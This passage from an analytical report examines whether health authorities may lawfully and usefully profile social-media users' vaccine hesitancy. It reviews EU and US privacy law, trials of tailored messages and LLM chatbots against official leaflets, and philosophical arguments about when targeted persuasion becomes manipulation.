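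One proposal would amend the GDPR to state that organisations may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. Supporters see it as a clarification, since many developers already rely on legitimate interest. Health authorities would gain little, because the GDPR does not let public authorities use this basis for their official tasks. A private company that sold vaccine hesitancy profiles might gain more, if the profiles contained no sensitive data.

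A separate proposal would relax the ban on processing sensitive data with AI, but only for data that an organisation did not set out to process. The Council of the EU wants to limit the exemption to "incidental and residual" processing. The exemption could help a developer whose training data happened to include some tweets about illness, but it would not help an authority that set out to learn people's views on vaccine mandates.

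The European Commission had also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which information might not count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the people it described. The Council of European Dentists (2026) warned that companies could then analyse or sell such data without following the rules on sensitive information. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the existing definition. The change would not have helped an authority planning outreach, because it has to be able to identify the people it profiles.

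### State and federal law in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers information held by doctors, insurers and similar organisations, but not what people post on X.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, and often requires consent to collect it. Nevada has a similar law. Washington's definition depends on a person's past, present or future health, so it would probably cover an inference that someone is unvaccinated but might not cover an inference that they distrust vaccines. The act also excludes some publicly available information, so it is unclear whether it applies to public tweets. California's general privacy law covers attitudes more directly, because it counts an inference as personal information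 if a business draws it to build a profile of a consumer's attitudes, among other traits.

These laws would do little to restrain a health department. Washington's act exempts government agencies and contractors that process health data for them, and California's applies mainly to for-profit businesses. A state agency could therefore carry out profiling without the permission that an insurer or data broker might need.

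The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include freedom of speech, unless a statute or the person concerned expressly authorises the record or it is relevant to authorised law enforcement. A CDC file that listed people's tweets about vaccines and labelled each author "undecided" or "Conspirator" would be hard to reconcile with this rule. But the rule does not apply to the state and local health departments that run most vaccination campaigns.

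In the United States, HIPAA also has a public-health exception. It allows doctors to give patients' information, without the patients' permission, to a public-health authority that is legally authorised to collect it to prevent or control disease. This helps a health department obtain vaccination records, but it does not address profiles built from social media. X's developer rules may restrict a state or local department more than any privacy statute does, and X can change them without notice.

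## Whether tailored messages lead more people to vaccinate

European law would require an authority to show that profiling is necessary, and therefore that it works. Authorities elsewhere also have a practical reason to check that it works, because profiling is worth its cost and risks only if messages written for people's particular doubts lead to more vaccinations than a good message written for everyone.

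What a trial can show depends on what the researchers compared the tailored message with.

| Comparison | What it can show | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored message or no message | Whether contacting people helps | Many, and intent usually rises |
| Tailored message or good general message | Whether knowing a person's reasons helps | Several, usually with little or no advantage |
| Message based on an inferred reason or on a declared one | How much is lost by guessing the reason | None known for vaccines |

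Many of these trials measured only intent to vaccinate, which researchers can ask about minutes after the message. Measuring uptake takes weeks or months, and uptake usually changes less than intent.

### Tailored messages and no message

*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a trial with 180 vaccine-hesitant American parents. Half of them viewed four panels about the MMR vaccine and then talked to a language model. The model used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own concerns and reasons instead of arguing. For the other parents, both the panels and the conversation were about car seats. The vaccine group ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of intent to vaccinate. The vaccine panels alone might have produced much of this gain, since the comparison group read nothing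 about vaccines.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a Chinese trial that measured behaviour as well as willingness to vaccinate. Parents of middle-school girls had access to a chatbot for two weeks. In that time, 49.1% of them consulted a health professional about the HPV vaccine, compared with 17.6% of parents who received usual care. The share of parents willing to vaccinate began at just under three-quarters and fell slightly in both groups. The chatbot seems to have done more to help willing parents act than to persuade doubtful ones, and an authority can offer that kind of help without knowing anyone's attitude.

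The trial described next, led by Neil Sehgal, compared a chatbot with official leaflets. Sehgal said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that it would have been easy to get a positive result by comparing the chatbot with nothing or with something very weak.

### A chatbot that knew each parent's main reason

The trial by Sehgal and colleagues (*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) included 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who had not received it or whose vaccination status the parent did not know. In a first survey, the parents rated possible reasons for not vaccinating from 0 to 100. Side effects had the highest average rating (70), followed by the view that vaccination was a family decision (68) and the child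 not being sexually active (65).

The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message. About a week after the first survey, another group read their own government's HPV materials (589 to 680 words), and the other two talked to chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave both chatbots the reason the parent had rated highest and told them to encourage vaccination. One chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, often with paragraphs and bullet points, while the other wrote no more than three sentences at a time. Parents spent at least three minutes reading or chatting.

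The table shows how each group differed from the parents who received no message. Intent is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the parents' average at the start was 27. Cohen's *d* is the difference in standard deviations.

| | Intent immediately | Intent after 15 days | Intent after 45 days | Odds ratio for reported vaccination by 45 days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official materials | +13.5 (*d* = 0.53) | +6.1 | +5.9 | 1.57 (0.82–3.03) |
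| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 (*d* = 0.48) | +3.3, not significant | +3.7, not significant | 1.72 (0.89–3.31) |
| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 (*d* = 0.33) | +3.8 | +3.0, not significant | 1.14 (0.56–2.29) |

Neither chatbot beat the official materials, and the one with short replies did significantly worse immediately afterwards. At 45 days, only the parents who had read the materials still reported higher intent than those who had received no message. But the gaps between the materials and the chatbots were then only two or three points and could have been chance, so the trial is weak evidence that the materials' effect lasts longer.

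No group reported significantly more vaccinations. This result is uncertain because only 82 children had received the vaccine by day 45. The intervals allow for anything from a small reduction in the odds of vaccination to a tripling for the chatbot with the usual style. Parents also had to arrange an appointment, so 45 days may have been too short. The researchers had planned for 431 parents per group but recruited about 324.

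The trial does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because chatbots and leaflets also differ in other ways. Still, if knowing a parent's main objection helped a lot, the chatbots should have done better than a leaflet that was the same for everyone. Sehgal and colleagues found in the conversations that personalised, empathetic exchanges were associated with lower intent to vaccinate afterwards, while appeals to experts and to protecting others were associated with higher intent. This does not show that empathy puts people off, because the more reluctant parents may have prompted the empathetic replies.

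A larger trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 Americans recruited in October 2025, who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. They talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, read a CDC brochure, or talked to the model about something else. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the vaccine conversation raised intent to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, while the brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. Neither difference between the vaccine conversation and the brochure was statistically significant. The vaccine conversation produced more increases of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data. Some people may benefit greatly from a conversation even if the average hardly changes.

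Both trials used models that are now old. The University of Maryland's *UMD researchers will use AI to help boost HPV vaccine confidence* announces two more trials, one that uses a CDC pamphlet as the comparison and one in Baltimore clinics.

### Trials that vary only the tailoring

A trial by Kwan and colleagues isolates the effect of tailoring better. It assigned 824 women who were pregnant or had a newborn to usual care or to one of two websites about infant vaccines, according to *Tailoring educational interventions targeting parental vaccine hesitancy* (Zappullo, Catalano and colleagues, 2026). *A Values-Tailored Web-Based Intervention for New Mothers to Increase Infant Vaccine Uptake* reports that the sites were identical except for their tailored parts. On the tailored site, each page opened with a short persuasive message that matched the woman's stated values and intention to vaccinate.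 Both sites raised intention to vaccinate above usual care by similar amounts. The trial is not conclusive, since Zappullo and colleagues rated its quality at only four stars out of ten.

Studies of uptake are no more encouraging. *Nudging toward vaccination*, a review, lists three American studies of tailored messages about the HPV vaccine, and the messages did not raise uptake in any of them. In *Effect of Electronic Outreach Using Patient Portal Messages on Well Child Care*, a standard message about a child's check-up did better than a tailored one. Among children old enough for the COVID-19 vaccine, 14 (16.7%) in the standard group received it within eight weeks, compared with four (4.8%) in the tailored group and three (3.7%) in the group that received no message. With so few children, the size of the gap means little, but the result does not support tailoring.

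The effect of tailoring also depends on which trait the message is matched to. Lu (2025), in *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, randomly assigned 1,435 American adults to one of four texts: a good general correction of false beliefs about vaccines, an AI-written correction designed for extraverts, another designed for people with pseudoscientific beliefs, or a text unrelated to vaccines. The version for extraverts reduced false beliefs about as well as the general correction, particularly among more extraverted people, but it did not improve attitudes to vaccination in general. The version for people with pseudoscientific beliefs did not work, and in some cases it backfired among those who held such beliefs strongly. This suggests that tailoring messages to hesitancy profiles may also fail, because those profiles classify people much more by belief than by personality.

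Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*, report the best result for personalisation. They gave people feedback about their own likely protection against COVID-19. In a sample of 882, the feedback brought people's sense of risk closer to their actual risk (*d* = 0.35), while a widely used intervention from a national public-health organisation had no effect (*d* = −0.03). The feedback also increased intentions to get vaccinated. Two months later, the participants' self-reported vaccination rates were 2 to 14 times the national rate.

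The uptake figure is much weaker evidence than the result on risk. People who volunteer for a study of immunity may be more likely than the average American to get vaccinated anyway, and the study compared participants with the whole country instead of a randomised group. The feedback also differed from the messages in the profiling proposal because it told people something about themselves that a general leaflet could not contain. An authority would learn little about someone's immunity from a profile of their opinions.

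### How much personalisation adds to AI persuasion

Research on political persuasion gives a more precise estimate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared language models with and without information about the person they were talking to. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial attitude, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their explanation of it. In other versions, the researchers trained models on people's attitudes, demographic details and politics. Across all methods, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and never by more than one point.

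Personalisation therefore probably helps a little, but the same study found much larger gains from bigger models and further training. An authority could use those improvements to write a better message for everyone, so better AI does not necessarily strengthen the case for profiling.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages matched to personality or values have worked better than generic ones in some experiments, while other large studies found that matching added little. The Zurich experiment on Reddit found no detectable benefit from profiling.

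### Inferred reasons and declared reasons

None of the vaccine trials above inferred people's attitudes from social media. Sehgal and colleagues asked parents to rate their reasons, and the tailored website used mothers' answers to a survey. Surveys are the usual basis for tailoring. *Immunity Awareness*, a systematic review, found that the web-based interventions that tailored vaccine messages used a baseline survey to do so. One app, MomsTalkShots, selects videos for parents according to their attitudes, beliefs and intentions.

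These trials therefore tailored messages using better information than a hesitancy profile is likely to provide. If a chatbot given a parent's own stated reason cannot outperform a leaflet, one given a guess based on two tweets probably won't either. People might sometimes post reasons they would not admit in a survey, but testing whether that makes posts a better basis for tailoring would require randomly assigning people to messages based on their posts or on their survey answers.

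A vaccination message tailored to a wrong guess about someone's attitudes might be less effective than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of charitable giving, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both experiments. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two.

Whether inferred tailoring beats a general message therefore depends on how often the inference is right. If *q* is the share of recipients whose reason the system infers correctly, tailoring helps on average only if

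*q* × (gain from the right reason) > (1 − *q*) × (loss from a wrong reason)

If *q* is 60%, personalised messages do better than a general message only when the gain from a correct inference is more than two-thirds as large as the loss from a wrong one. If correct personalisation brings no gain, as in one of the two donation experiments, any wrong inference makes the campaign do worse than it would with a general message. The reasons people state themselves can also be wrong or incomplete, but *q* should then be much closer to 1.

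### Large trials of advertising on social media

The best evidence on persuading people through the platforms themselves comes from advertising. In *Digital public health interventions at scale*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments in which 174 organisations tested COVID-19 vaccine advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. The platform withheld each advertisement from a random group of users, and surveyed people in that group and in the group shown the advertisement.

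On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from 55.7%. They worked best on knowledge of how to get vaccinated, which rose by 1.23 points. They had no detectable average effect on willingness to get vaccinated.

Athey and colleagues estimate that it cost $3.41 to change one person's survey answer and $5.68 to gain one vaccination. Nobody recorded whether the people who saw the advertisements got vaccinated, so the researchers estimated the second figure by dividing the first by 0.6, the relationship they had found between survey answers and vaccination rates across American counties. This assumes that answers changed by an advertisement lead to vaccinations at the same rate, which may not be true if the effect fades or people cannot get to a clinic.

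Even if the estimate is too low, mass advertising may be good value. But the small effects make tailoring difficult, because an authority has to find out which message works best for each profile. The average experiment had 1,861 responses and could reliably detect only effects of about six points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.55-point difference between two messages at the usual significance level, an authority would need about 128,000 people per message, or 256,000 in total. None of the nine profiles in the 2022 study is that large, and the largest, "Undecided", has 177,836 members. An authority would mostly have to guess which message suits which profile, unless tailoring had much larger effects than advertisements usually do.

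Winters, Christie and colleagues (2023), in *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage*, measured vaccine uptake. With UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, they ran campaigns in Ukraine, India and Pakistan that reached more than 110 million Facebook users. They used surveys and an analysis of public posts to design messages for each country, and tested the messages beforehand. Some appealed to moral values, such as liberty in Ukraine and national pride in India. This resembles the tailoring in the profiling proposal, except that the messages were tailored to whole countries.

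The researchers then compared official vaccination records. In Ukraine they varied when each province received the campaign, and in India they randomly chose 40 of 174 districts. Neither trial found an effect. The relative vaccination rate was 0.93 in Ukraine (95% interval 0.86 to 1.01) and 0.85 in India (0.70 to 1.04), so any increase was probably no more than a few per cent. The Pakistani study had no comparison group and was too imprecise to be informative.

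Timing may explain part of this. The campaigns ran between late 2021 and March 2022, when many of the people easiest to persuade had probably already been vaccinated, and the Ukrainian trial ended on the day of Russia's full-scale invasion. Winters and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook campaign for the HPV vaccine in Philadelphia that also had little effect, reaching more than 155,000 people and leading two teenagers to get vaccinated.

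### A simulation that favours targeting

In a computer simulation, Ancona, Lo Iudice and colleagues (2022) found that targeted campaigns always outperformed mass campaigns, increasing the expected number of vaccinated people by up to 5% more than mass campaigns did (*A model-based opinion dynamics approach to tackle vaccine hesitancy*).

In the simulation, each person has a probability *p* of accepting a vaccine. At each step, it moves towards the average among the person's friends:

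new *p* = λ × (friends' average *p*) + (1 − λ) × (starting *p*)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how susceptible the person is to influence. A campaign acts as an extra friend whose *p* is always 1. It can influence everyone weakly or a chosen few strongly. The researchers tried targeting the people with the most friends, the friends of vaccine opponents, and the most susceptible people. The 5% gain appeared when the campaign had enough resources to influence a quarter of the population at full strength.

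Several assumptions produce this result:

- The 1,446 people and their friendships come from an old Facebook network, while their willingness to get vaccinated comes from a survey of 1,004 Italians in 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine existed.
- The researchers assigned the survey answers to people in the network at random, so friends were no more likely to agree with each other than strangers were.
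- A person's stated willingness translates directly into a probability of getting vaccinated.
- A campaign at full strength replaces the influence of all of a person's friends.
- The best strategy in larger campaigns requires knowing how susceptible each person is.

The fourth assumption is especially generous. The average λ is 0.58, so targeting a person with an even chance of vaccinating would immediately raise that chance to 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. That is a gain of 29 percentage points, whereas real advertisements changed survey answers by about half a point. The simulation also doesn't test tailoring, since the campaign has the same effect whatever its message. Ancona and colleagues present the work as a first step and acknowledge that using information from social media to target people may violate their privacy.

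### Reminders, easier access and lower costs

Health authorities could spend the money in other ways. *Recipient-focused interventions to increase vaccine uptake in high and upper-middle income countries* (Davies, Davies and colleagues, University of Bristol, 2025) combined 223 randomised trials that measured uptake. An odds ratio above 1 means that more people got vaccinated than in the control groups.

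| Intervention | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds combined | 2.09 | 1.66–2.63 |
| Lower costs or payments | 1.87 | 1.47–2.40 |
| Easier access | 1.74 | 1.35–2.26 |
| Education with reminders | 1.47 | 1.29–1.67 |
| Reminders | 1.36 | 1.22–1.50 |
| Education | 1.33 | 1.19–1.49 |

Easier access includes evening and weekend appointments and vaccination at more places. The advantage of payments and lower costs may have shrunk since the pandemic; their odds ratio was 1.35 in trials from 2020 onwards. The effects of easier access, education and reminders stayed stable.

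Reminders can work well where people already intend to vaccinate. In *Effect of Mobile Phone Text Message Reminders*, a trial in northwest Ethiopia, 82.6% of infants whose families received text messages completed their vaccinations, compared with 70.9% of the other infants. Athey and colleagues cite a Californian study in which two text reminders about COVID-19 vaccination raised uptake by 3.57 and 1.06 percentage points.

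The Bristol team then used 237 trials with 4.4 million participants to estimate what each component of an intervention added when everything else stayed the same (Davies, Davies and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of interventions to increase vaccine uptake*). Each number in the table is the odds ratio with the component divided by the odds ratio without it.

| Group | Components that helped | Components that seemed to reduce uptake |
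|---|---|---|
| Children (through their parents) | Payments to cover costs (3.01), decision aids (2.73) | None clearly |
| Adolescents and young adults | Information on social responsibility and norms (2.62), personal delivery (2.13) | Decision aids (0.43) |
| Adults | Contact with a human instead of an automated system (1.86), motivational interviewing (1.79), more opportunities to get vaccinated (1.63), payments to cover costs (1.47), help with appointments (1.38) | Automated interaction instead of none (0.72) |

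Financial incentives and more opportunities to get vaccinated helped in trials for underserved groups, such as poorer people and ethnic minorities. Reminders had no clear effect in any age group once the analysis accounted for the other components, although some evidence suggested that they helped underserved groups. The estimates for single components are less certain than those for broad categories. Two-thirds of the trials took place in the United States.

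These results give some support to tailoring, because what works differs between groups. But the groups in the table are defined by age, which a health service already has in its records. Motivational interviewers also adapt to each person, but they do so by asking them questions. The low figure for automated interaction with adults is weak evidence against modern chatbots, because most of the trials took place before 2020 and automated interaction appeared to help in later ones.

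### How much better a tailored message would have to be

A message can be more persuasive and still lead to fewer vaccinations if it reaches fewer people. In the invented example of 100,000 users, 10,000 are undecided. The system finds 7,000 of them, and only 1,190 of those answer the questionnaire and pass.

Suppose that 20% of the undecided would get vaccinated without any outreach. Davies and colleagues calculate that a typical educational intervention would raise this to 25%, and that adding more opportunities to get vaccinated would raise it to 33%. For a tailored message to match the general one,

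gain needed = gain from the general message / share of undecided people reached

| Outreach | Undecided people reached | Uptake among them | Extra people vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| General leaflet | 10,000 | 25% | 500 |
| General leaflet and more opportunities | 10,000 | 33% | 1,300 |
| Tailored message to flagged users | 7,000 | 27% needed to match the leaflet | 500 |
| Tailored message to those who pass the questionnaire | 1,190 | 62% needed to match the leaflet | 500 |

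Without the questionnaire, the tailored message has to produce a gain 1.43 times as large as the leaflet's, and with the questionnaire, 8.4 times as large. In the two HPV trials that compared chatbots with official materials, the chatbots' immediate effect on intent was between 0.62 and 1.40 times that of the materials. Even the highest ratio is just below 1.43, although it came from a conversation in which people could state their own concerns, and it may have been due to chance.

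The tailored message needs a still larger gain because a leaflet can also reach people who don't use the platform. According to Winters and colleagues, Facebook users made up about 60% of adults in Ukraine and 36% in the Indian districts they studied. At 60%, the 10,000 undecided users would be among about 16,700 undecided residents, and the tailored message to flagged users would need a gain of 12 percentage points to match the leaflet's five. At 36%, it would need 20 points.

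An authority could avoid this problem by sending the leaflet to everyone and a tailored version to the people it had flagged. Any improvement from tailoring would then be a net gain. If tailoring added 0.43 points, as in the study of political persuasion, and the full effect carried over to vaccination, it would produce about 30 extra vaccinations among the 7,000 undecided people flagged. The authority would have profiled 100,000 people to get them. A text reminder that raised uptake by between 1.06 and 3.57 points, as in California, would add between 106 and 357 vaccinations among all 10,000 undecided people. They would probably respond less than the Californian patients did, but even a third of the smaller effect would add about 35.

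## When tailored persuasion becomes manipulation

A health authority may wrong a woman with a message that works by bypassing her judgement, even if the software infers her doubts correctly, everything in the message is true, and she gets vaccinated. Philosophers disagree about when persuasion bypasses judgement, and which tailored messages an authority may send depends partly on who is right.

### Two true messages to the same woman

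Suppose the woman has tweeted, "Can anyone explain how they tested the vaccine so fast?" From the rest of her posts, software infers that she is undecided and that loyalty to her family and town matters a great deal to her. The health department considers two messages:

- A safety answer: "Researchers ran some stages of the trials at the same time instead of one after another. Here is how many people took part, what side effects they had, and what we still don't know."
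- A loyalty appeal: "People in this town look after their own. Most of your neighbours have already had the vaccine."

The safety answer responds to a question she asked, while the loyalty appeal leaves it unanswered and relies on a conclusion about her character that she never stated. Weinzierl and Harabagiu's proposal could produce either message, because they want outreach to address people's moral priorities as well as their concerns.

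### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences a person's decision by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. These vulnerabilities include mental shortcuts that most people share, such as following the crowd, as well as an individual's own fears, hopes and desires.

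By this definition, someone who persuades by offering reasons is not manipulating, and neither is a robber who threatens violence, because both act openly. Lying is one kind of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate others while saying only true things.

One of their examples resembles vaccine outreach. A doctor who advertises contact details on a health website is unlikely to be manipulating visitors. But a psychiatrist would be manipulating people by showing advertisements only to those suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably felt worst. The advertisement could be the same in both cases, but the psychiatrist's timing exploits a weakness that the viewers do not know anyone has detected.

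The safety answer passes this test easily. The woman can see what it claims, check it and reject it. She may object to the department reading her tweets, but learning this would not change how good the trial evidence is.

The loyalty appeal is harder to judge. Anyone can recognise it as an appeal to loyalty, and a council could print it on a poster. But the woman cannot see that the department chose it because software predicted it would work on her, or that a neighbour received an appeal to personal freedom instead. Mentioning her neighbours also exploits the tendency to follow others, which Susser and colleagues list among a manipulator's tools. Yet loyalty is not obviously a weakness, and if she gets vaccinated to protect her town, she may be acting on one of her deepest values. The appeal fits the definition best if the department uses her loyalty to distract her from a question it would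 prefer not to answer.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it benefits them, because the harm lies in how they come to decide. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. A large enough benefit can still justify the harm, for instance if manipulation is the only way to save someone in immediate danger. A vaccination campaign will rarely meet that condition, particularly when the department could answer the woman's question.

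Susser (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for Digitally Targeted Public Health Interventions*, applies this view to health agencies. He would judge targeted messages case by case, weighing the severity of the health risk and how far the agency can reduce the potential harms, and he contrasts promoting healthy diets with preventing suicide or countering misinformation in a pandemic. If an agency goes ahead, he wants the message to make clear who is behind it, why this person is seeing it, where to find out more and how to opt out of future messages, none of which the loyalty appeal, as written, makes clear.

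### Persuasion that looks like information

Susser's list would not cover a signed and labelled message that leaves out a side effect. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2025) addresses this problem by distinguishing persuaders from informers. A persuader wants a particular result and selects the reasons that favour it. An informer tries to give an accurate and balanced picture, and includes what they judge the recipient would find relevant given the recipient's values. An informer may still recommend vaccination. Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it gives a one-sided picture but looks like information, with a neutral tone and perhaps some numbers.

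One common method is to describe benefits and harms on different scales. Brown's example is a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If 2% of patients would have a heart attack without the drug, it would prevent five heart attacks and cause one liver injury per 1,000 patients. That may be a good trade-off, but the ratio is five to one, while comparing 25% with 0.1% makes it look like 250 to one.

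Brown uses the case of a patient, Craig, to explain why this is wrong. Craig's doctor talks at length about the virtues of assistive technologies and hardly mentions their drawbacks, so Craig will reasonably conclude that none are worth mentioning. People assume that a speaker who seems to be trying to inform them will mention any drawbacks that matter, and the doctor takes advantage of this assumption.

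By this standard, the safety answer is the riskier of the two messages because it looks like information. If the department gave the number of trial volunteers but left out a known rare side effect, it would mislead the woman about what she asked, even though every sentence was true. The version above avoids this by including side effects and unknowns. The loyalty appeal is not presented as balanced. Brown notes that campaigns that shame smokers are at least open about trying to persuade, although she does not conclude that they are acceptable.

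Her account also allows an honest use of an inferred value. If the department believes that the woman cares about protecting her neighbours, it could tell her how well the vaccine prevents people from infecting others, even if that protection is only partial and lasts a few months. The department would be using her concern to choose which facts to give her, and she could still find them unconvincing.

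Brown accepts that persuasion might be justified in some emergencies, most plausibly when other people face serious harm. Vaccination outreach during a measles outbreak comes closer to this exception than most dietary advice does. The outbreak might excuse a blunt appeal to loyalty, but it is harder to see how it could excuse hiding a side effect, because people who found out might ignore the department's advice in the next outbreak.

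### Does personalisation make it worse?

In *Is it getting too personal?*, Holmen (2023) argues that personalised advertising threatens autonomy no more than generic advertising does. He imagines always buying lace-up shoes from the same shop. One day he picks a pair sold without laces, and an employee who remembers his earlier purchases offers him laces. In Holmen's view, the employee has predicted his preferences without his consent but has done nothing wrong. He concludes that such predictions cannot be what makes personalised advertising objectionable, and he sees no relevant difference when an algorithm makes them.

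The example supports the safety answer better than the loyalty appeal. The customer can guess how the employee knew about the laces and can say no. The woman could likewise guess that the safety answer was related to her tweet, but she could not easily find out why the department wrote to her about loyalty. The important difference is whether she can recognise the prediction, which does not depend on whether a person or an algorithm made it.

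Some critics say that personalised advertisements narrow people's knowledge and choices. Holmen replies that nobody chooses with full information, and that an advertisement for one shampoo does not remove the others from the shops. It may even tell people about an option they did not know they had. This defends both messages well, since the woman can still read about the vaccine elsewhere and refuse it. But it does not answer Brown, who asks only for balance from a source that people expect to be balanced, which is much less than full information.

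Even if Holmen is right that the two kinds of advertising are morally equivalent, that doesn't make either acceptable. If a billboard pressured people into ignoring a reasonable doubt, a personalised version would be no better. His argument gives the department reason to worry more about a message's content than about whether it is personalised, and the safety answer is still better in content.

The best argument against treating tailoring itself as manipulation is that doctors do it in ordinary appointments. Few people object when a doctor asks about a patient's worries and answers them. The doctor may even use something the patient has not mentioned. For example, a doctor who notices a photograph of a new grandchild on a patient's phone might tell her that whooping cough is most dangerous to babies.

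However, the patient came for advice, knows who is speaking and can see how the doctor learned about the baby. She can also interrupt to say that she has already had the vaccine. The same remark would probably feel very different if the doctor had secretly read her tweets the night before. A health department that sends a tailored message knows about the patient, as the doctor does, but doesn't talk with her. It could make some conversation possible by adding a nurse's phone number to the safety answer. Adding a number to the loyalty appeal would help less, because the appeal gives her nothing to ask about.

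### Countering other people's manipulation

The loyalty appeal might be easier to defend if someone else had manipulated the woman first. Wilkinson's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* discusses a Californian advertisement in which glamorous men light cigarettes at a party, the cigarettes wilt, and a beautiful woman walks away. The voiceover links smoking to impotence. Wilkinson accepts that the advertisement may be manipulative, since it plays on male fears and leaves unclear how likely impotence is. But tobacco companies had already spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy.

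Wilkinson gives two reasons why such "counter-manipulation" might not reduce anyone's autonomy. It might jolt smokers into thinking for themselves, and so gain autonomy for them. Or it might replace the tobacco companies' influence with the health department's, which would leave smokers as manipulated as before but healthier. He contrasts this with a campaign for breast screening that uses maternal guilt and selective evidence. As far as he knows, nobody has successfully manipulated women into avoiding screening, so there would be no manipulation to counter.

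Vaccination falls between these examples. Some opponents manipulate people, as the US military did with its fake accounts in the Philippines. But the woman who asked about testing may just have been curious, and many doubts have nothing to do with misinformation. A profile can show that she has doubts but not where they came from, so the department could not tell whether it was countering manipulation or introducing it.

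Wilkinson also requires that the health campaign use no worse methods than its opponents, and he says that freeing people from manipulation is better than replacing one manipulator with another. In his view, agencies must also consider whether to risk their reputations and the public's trust. His argument could justify a vivid public campaign against a widely heard false claim, but it gives much less support to privately appealing to the loyalty of a woman who asked a fair question.

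### When the sender is a government

The UK government already uses targeted advertising to change people's behaviour. Collier, Flynn and colleagues (2022), in *Influence government*, examined 154 public documents and web pages, including government strategies, contractors' websites and reports of campaigns. In one campaign, the Home Office used smart speakers to send fire-safety messages to people who had recently bought candles. Hitchcock (2021), in *Study finds government using personal data to target messages*, attributes this example to a Government Communication Service podcast. The advice was presumably sound, but someone who hears it at home might wonder what else the Home Office knows about their shopping.

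Two English councils, Luton and Hackney, have used similar methods to try to reach Muslims with advertisements about COVID-19 vaccines. Meta does not let advertisers select people by religion, so the councils selected people by interests such as "Glossary of Islam" and "Muslim world". *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes these campaigns in its analysis of 15,325 advertisements by 363 public-sector advertisers, which used a library that Meta makes available to researchers.

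Hackney's advertisement featured a local doctor who answered a specific piece of misinformation in depth. It resembles the safety answer because it gave residents reasons they could assess. Luton's advertisement featured interviews with vaccinated cricketers and relied more on admiration, although seeing a familiar person vaccinated without trouble can also give people good reason to feel reassured. Both councils guessed residents' religion, not their views on vaccines, so neither used hesitancy profiles. Collier and colleagues criticise such campaigns for relying on a simplistic picture of Muslims that leaves little room for people who are not observant.

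People have more reason to worry about persuasion by a government than by a company because of the government's power. Residents cannot avoid a health department as easily as shoppers can avoid a brand, and the department may also run their clinic or enforce vaccination rules at their children's school. *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy* (Andrić and Kasirzadeh, 2023) identifies three problems with targeting by governments, involving transparency, privacy and equality.

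The public cannot easily challenge advertisements it never sees. A journalist can photograph an offensive poster but may not notice an advertisement shown only to selected residents. According to Andrić and Kasirzadeh, the UK government had never published a full list of its targeted campaigns. Meta's ad library has since made many of them visible, but it is incomplete and covers only Meta's platforms.

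Secrecy matters more for appeals to values than for answers to questions. Everyone who asks about vaccine testing can receive the same answer, and an outside scientist who sees it can correct any errors. But a department could tell one resident that vaccination is a duty to the town and another that it is purely a personal choice. They would discover the contradiction only if they compared messages.

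On privacy, Andrić and Kasirzadeh compare targeted messages with older campaigns aimed at groups. A smoker who sees a leaflet about smoking knows why it concerns her, but the government chooses who receives a targeted message by monitoring people, probably without their consent. They argue that people who know about this monitoring may censor themselves, particularly if they belong to groups that already have reason to distrust the state.

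Targeting can also create inequality by building prejudice into public policy. Andrić and Kasirzadeh describe a Home Office-backed campaign against knife crime that aimed online messages at young Black men in poor parts of London. The campaign also printed messages on boxes in fried chicken restaurants, which repeated a racist stereotype. Vaccine outreach could create a less visible inequality. If a model predicted that graduates respond to evidence and other people respond to emotion, the department might send trial results to graduates and loyalty appeals to everyone else. Even if each group received the message most likely to persuade it, the department would be treating only graduates as deserving an explanation.

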